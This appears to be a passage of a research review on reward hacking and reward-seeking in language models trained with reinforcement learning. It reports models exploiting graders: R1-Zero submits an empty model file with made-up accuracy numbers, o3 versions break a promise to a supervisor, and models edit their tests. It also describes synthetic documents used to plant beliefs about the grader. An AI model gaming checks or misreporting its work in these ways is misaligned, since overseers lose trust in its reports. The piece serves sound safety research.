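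Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first to reason, at least partly with reinforcement learning. The second model's exploit rate was higher in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. The smallest rise was in a pair from the OLMo family, where the first model had already learned from the written reasoning of two models trained with reinforcement learning.

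Averaged over the models, exploit rates rose in seven of the eight settings. They rose by 301 percent in the three coding settings and by 43 percent in the other five. These are relative increases, so they depend heavily on the starting rate. For example, a 15-point rise from 5 percent is a 300 percent increase, while a 13-point rise from 30 percent is only a 43 percent increase.

The larger rise in coding fits the idea that exploits carry over mainly to similar tasks, since developers had trained all of these models on mathematics and code. The smaller rise elsewhere suggests that something more general carries over too. But part of the increase may come from greater ability, because some of the earlier models had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings and couldn't have carried out the exploit even if inclined to.

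Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found a larger difference between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek developed V3 mainly by fine-tuning it on examples, and R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. The benchmark gives an agent files, a command line and a multi-step task, such as cleaning data and then training a small model on it. V3 used exploits in 0.6 percent of its attempts (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5). The gap was similar in all four types of task.

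In one attempt, R1-Zero was supposed to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the grading program and found that the program only checked for a model file and some numbers in the right format. So R1-Zero submitted an empty file and made up plausible numbers, describing this in its reasoning as a sensible use of limited time.

None of the 13 models exploited less on the harder versions of these tasks, which had more data, tighter limits and more distractions but the same opportunities to exploit. An honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12.

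| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone is too small to be statistically reliable, but the pattern across all 13 models is reliable. So a model that never exploits on ordinary tasks may still do so when honest work becomes harder. V3 also exploited more on the harder tasks, so this effect doesn't require R1-Zero's kind of training.

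### What the model pairs leave out

None of these comparisons can show which reward schedule was responsible. V3 and R1-Zero differ in all their training after pretraining, including the examples, the practice problems and how long they learned to reason. Thaman acknowledges this and treats the comparison as observational. The pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied have the same problem. The researchers could not tell whether training had rewarded exploits that then carried over to new tasks, or had taught a style of reasoning that happens to find them.

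More reasoning doesn't account for the results in any simple way. When the same researchers let finished models reason for longer, every model's average exploit rate rose slightly, but each model's rate fell in at least one setting. Two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates when they did not reason.

Above all, the models in each pair differ in how much reinforcement learning they had, and no pair compares frequent reward with rare reward or step rewards with outcome rewards. Anthropic also trains Claude models with reinforcement learning, including the one with no exploits on the standard tasks, so the details of training must matter. R1-Zero's exploit rate might have been closer to V3's if it had trained on easier problems or with a verifier that was harder to fool.

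### Models that follow the verifier

A higher exploit rate could mean that a model knows more tricks, or that it has learned to work out what the verifier rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) calls the second possibility reward-seeking and distinguishes it from exploiting. The boat in CoastRunners exploited its reward function without any concept of reward. A model that considered cheating on a test, decided that the verifier would probably catch it, and solved the problem honestly would be reward-seeking, even though it did what its designers wanted.

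Because reward-seeking can produce good behaviour, an observer can't measure it just by counting exploits. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, instead changed what models believed about the verifier, which they call the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the verifier prefers single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones, and the other copy read the reverse. Both then wrote programs. If *R*₁ is the share of programs with single quotation marks from the first copy and *R*₂ is the share from the second, then

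gap = *R*₁ − *R*₂

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the verifier against users. The documents had to describe a conflict between the two, because a model told only about the verifier's taste might have assumed that users shared it and changed its style to please them.

The researchers first tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the verifier, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most comparisons, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the verifier in three of four tests. The method therefore seems better at detecting changes than at measuring exactly whom a model follows.

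They then applied it to four saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average over 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the verifier, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties, the gap changed much less during training. This makes it unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

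The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using the tool.

| Saved version | Broke the promise when the verifier rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the verifier rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the verifier rewarded honesty. Its behavior had come to depend much more on what it believed would earn reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

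Højmark and colleagues tested whether learning an exploit has the same effect by examining two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming problems with tests the models could edit. Both had learned to edit the tests. In a choice between two ways of writing a list in code, training had raised the average gap in the verifier's favour from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned more than how to edit them.

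This is the most direct evidence that the effects of exploit training carry over to new tasks, but the researchers compared each model only with its version before training. They had no control model trained on the same problems with locked tests, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have caused some of the change, as it seems to have done in o3.

The o3 result also comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a first attempt to find the effect in another model, compared versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find it. Olmo 3 is a different model with different training, so the two results can both be right, and they suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't make every model reward-seeking. Exploit rates did rise in an OLMo pair that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, though this was the smallest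 rise they measured. Exploits can evidently become more common in a model family without a detectable increase in reward-seeking.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training can make a trait more common even if the verifier never checks for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose a training step multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor *w* that averages 1, and *s* is 1 for answers that show a trait and 0 for the rest. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

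Δ*T* = Cov(*w*, *s*)

The right-hand side is the covariance of *w* and *s*, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose half of a model's answers begin by restating the question, and 60 percent of those are correct, compared with 40 percent of the others. If a training step multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8, the share that restate the question rises from 50 to 52 percent, even if restating the question didn't help the model. In a simulation in the paper, traits became more common when they were correlated with success and less common when they were correlated with failure, although the reward didn't depend on them.

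Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes mathematically which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several models and training methods. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

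A simplified calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose training consists of 100,000 attempts, and a strategy takes hold once it has earned 400 rewards, which is within the range Lyu and colleagues observed for exploits. In each environment, 2 percent of attempts use a trick that works only there, and 0.5 percent use a strategy that works in every environment, such as working out what the verifier checks. Both always earn a reward.

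| Number of environments | Rewards for each local trick | Rewards for the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 4 | 500 | 500 |
| 20 | 100 | 500 |

With a single environment, the local trick takes hold after 20,000 attempts, long before the general strategy does. With 20 environments, no local trick earns enough rewards to take hold, but the general strategy still does. The general strategy gets ahead once there are more than four environments, because it starts out a quarter as common as each trick. If it started out an eighth as common, it would need more than eight environments. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, found a similar trade-off, in which greater variety can make up for a lower starting rate of reward-seeking.

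The calculation assumes that a reward in one environment strengthens the general strategy equally in all the others. Real models probably fall somewhere between that and learning each environment separately, but what they learn can sometimes transfer strongly. In one run in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, the agent never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during training, but its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

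Variety in training favours general strategies over local ones, whether they are exploits or honest work. Careful reading and checking help in many environments, so they should benefit too. Eisenberger reports that students who practised three kinds of difficult task later wrote longer and better essays than students who practised only one kind for the same number of trials. Variety can therefore strengthen industriousness as well as reward-seeking, depending on which is rewarded in training.

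Reward-seeking has an advantage because a model that works out what the verifier checks can earn reward by cheating where there is a loophole and by working honestly where there isn't. Closing some of the loopholes would make the model cheat less often without necessarily making it less reward-seeking.

### A test that changes only the schedule

To find out how a reward schedule affects what a model learns, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different schedules, with the rest of the training matched across schedules. All the copies would make the same number of attempts at the same programming problems. Some would earn reward for every program that passes the tests, and others for only 30 percent of those programs, chosen at random. Half of the copies on each schedule would be able to edit the tests.

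The researchers would then test every copy on unrelated tasks without further training. The customer service, sales and email settings would suit this, because a model doesn't need to program well to exploit them. Comparing copies trained with locked tests to copies trained with editable tests would show whether learning an exploit in programming makes a model exploit elsewhere. Any difference between the two schedules among copies with locked tests would show an effect of the schedule itself, since none of those copies could have earned reward by editing the tests. The researchers could also use the invented documents of Højmark and colleagues to check whether the copies had become more reward-seeking.

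Studying learned industriousness would require a separate comparison, with locked tests throughout. One set of copies would practise on hard problems that they sometimes solve, and another on easy ones. If Eisenberger's theory applies to models, the first set should exploit less on the unrelated tasks. The control with easy and unsolvable anagrams would not work in group-relative training, which needs both successes and failures within a group. The easy problems should therefore be hard enough that some attempts fail, and the researchers would have to adjust the size of the updates so that both sets of copies change by a similar amount.

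Each condition would again need many copies. A further set of runs could spread the same number of attempts over one, four or twenty environments. If exploit rates on unrelated tasks rose with the number of environments only when the agent could edit the tests, then training on more varied environments would be making agents more likely to carry over a habit learned from exploits. If reward-seeking rose even with locked tests, closing loopholes would not be enough to prevent it.
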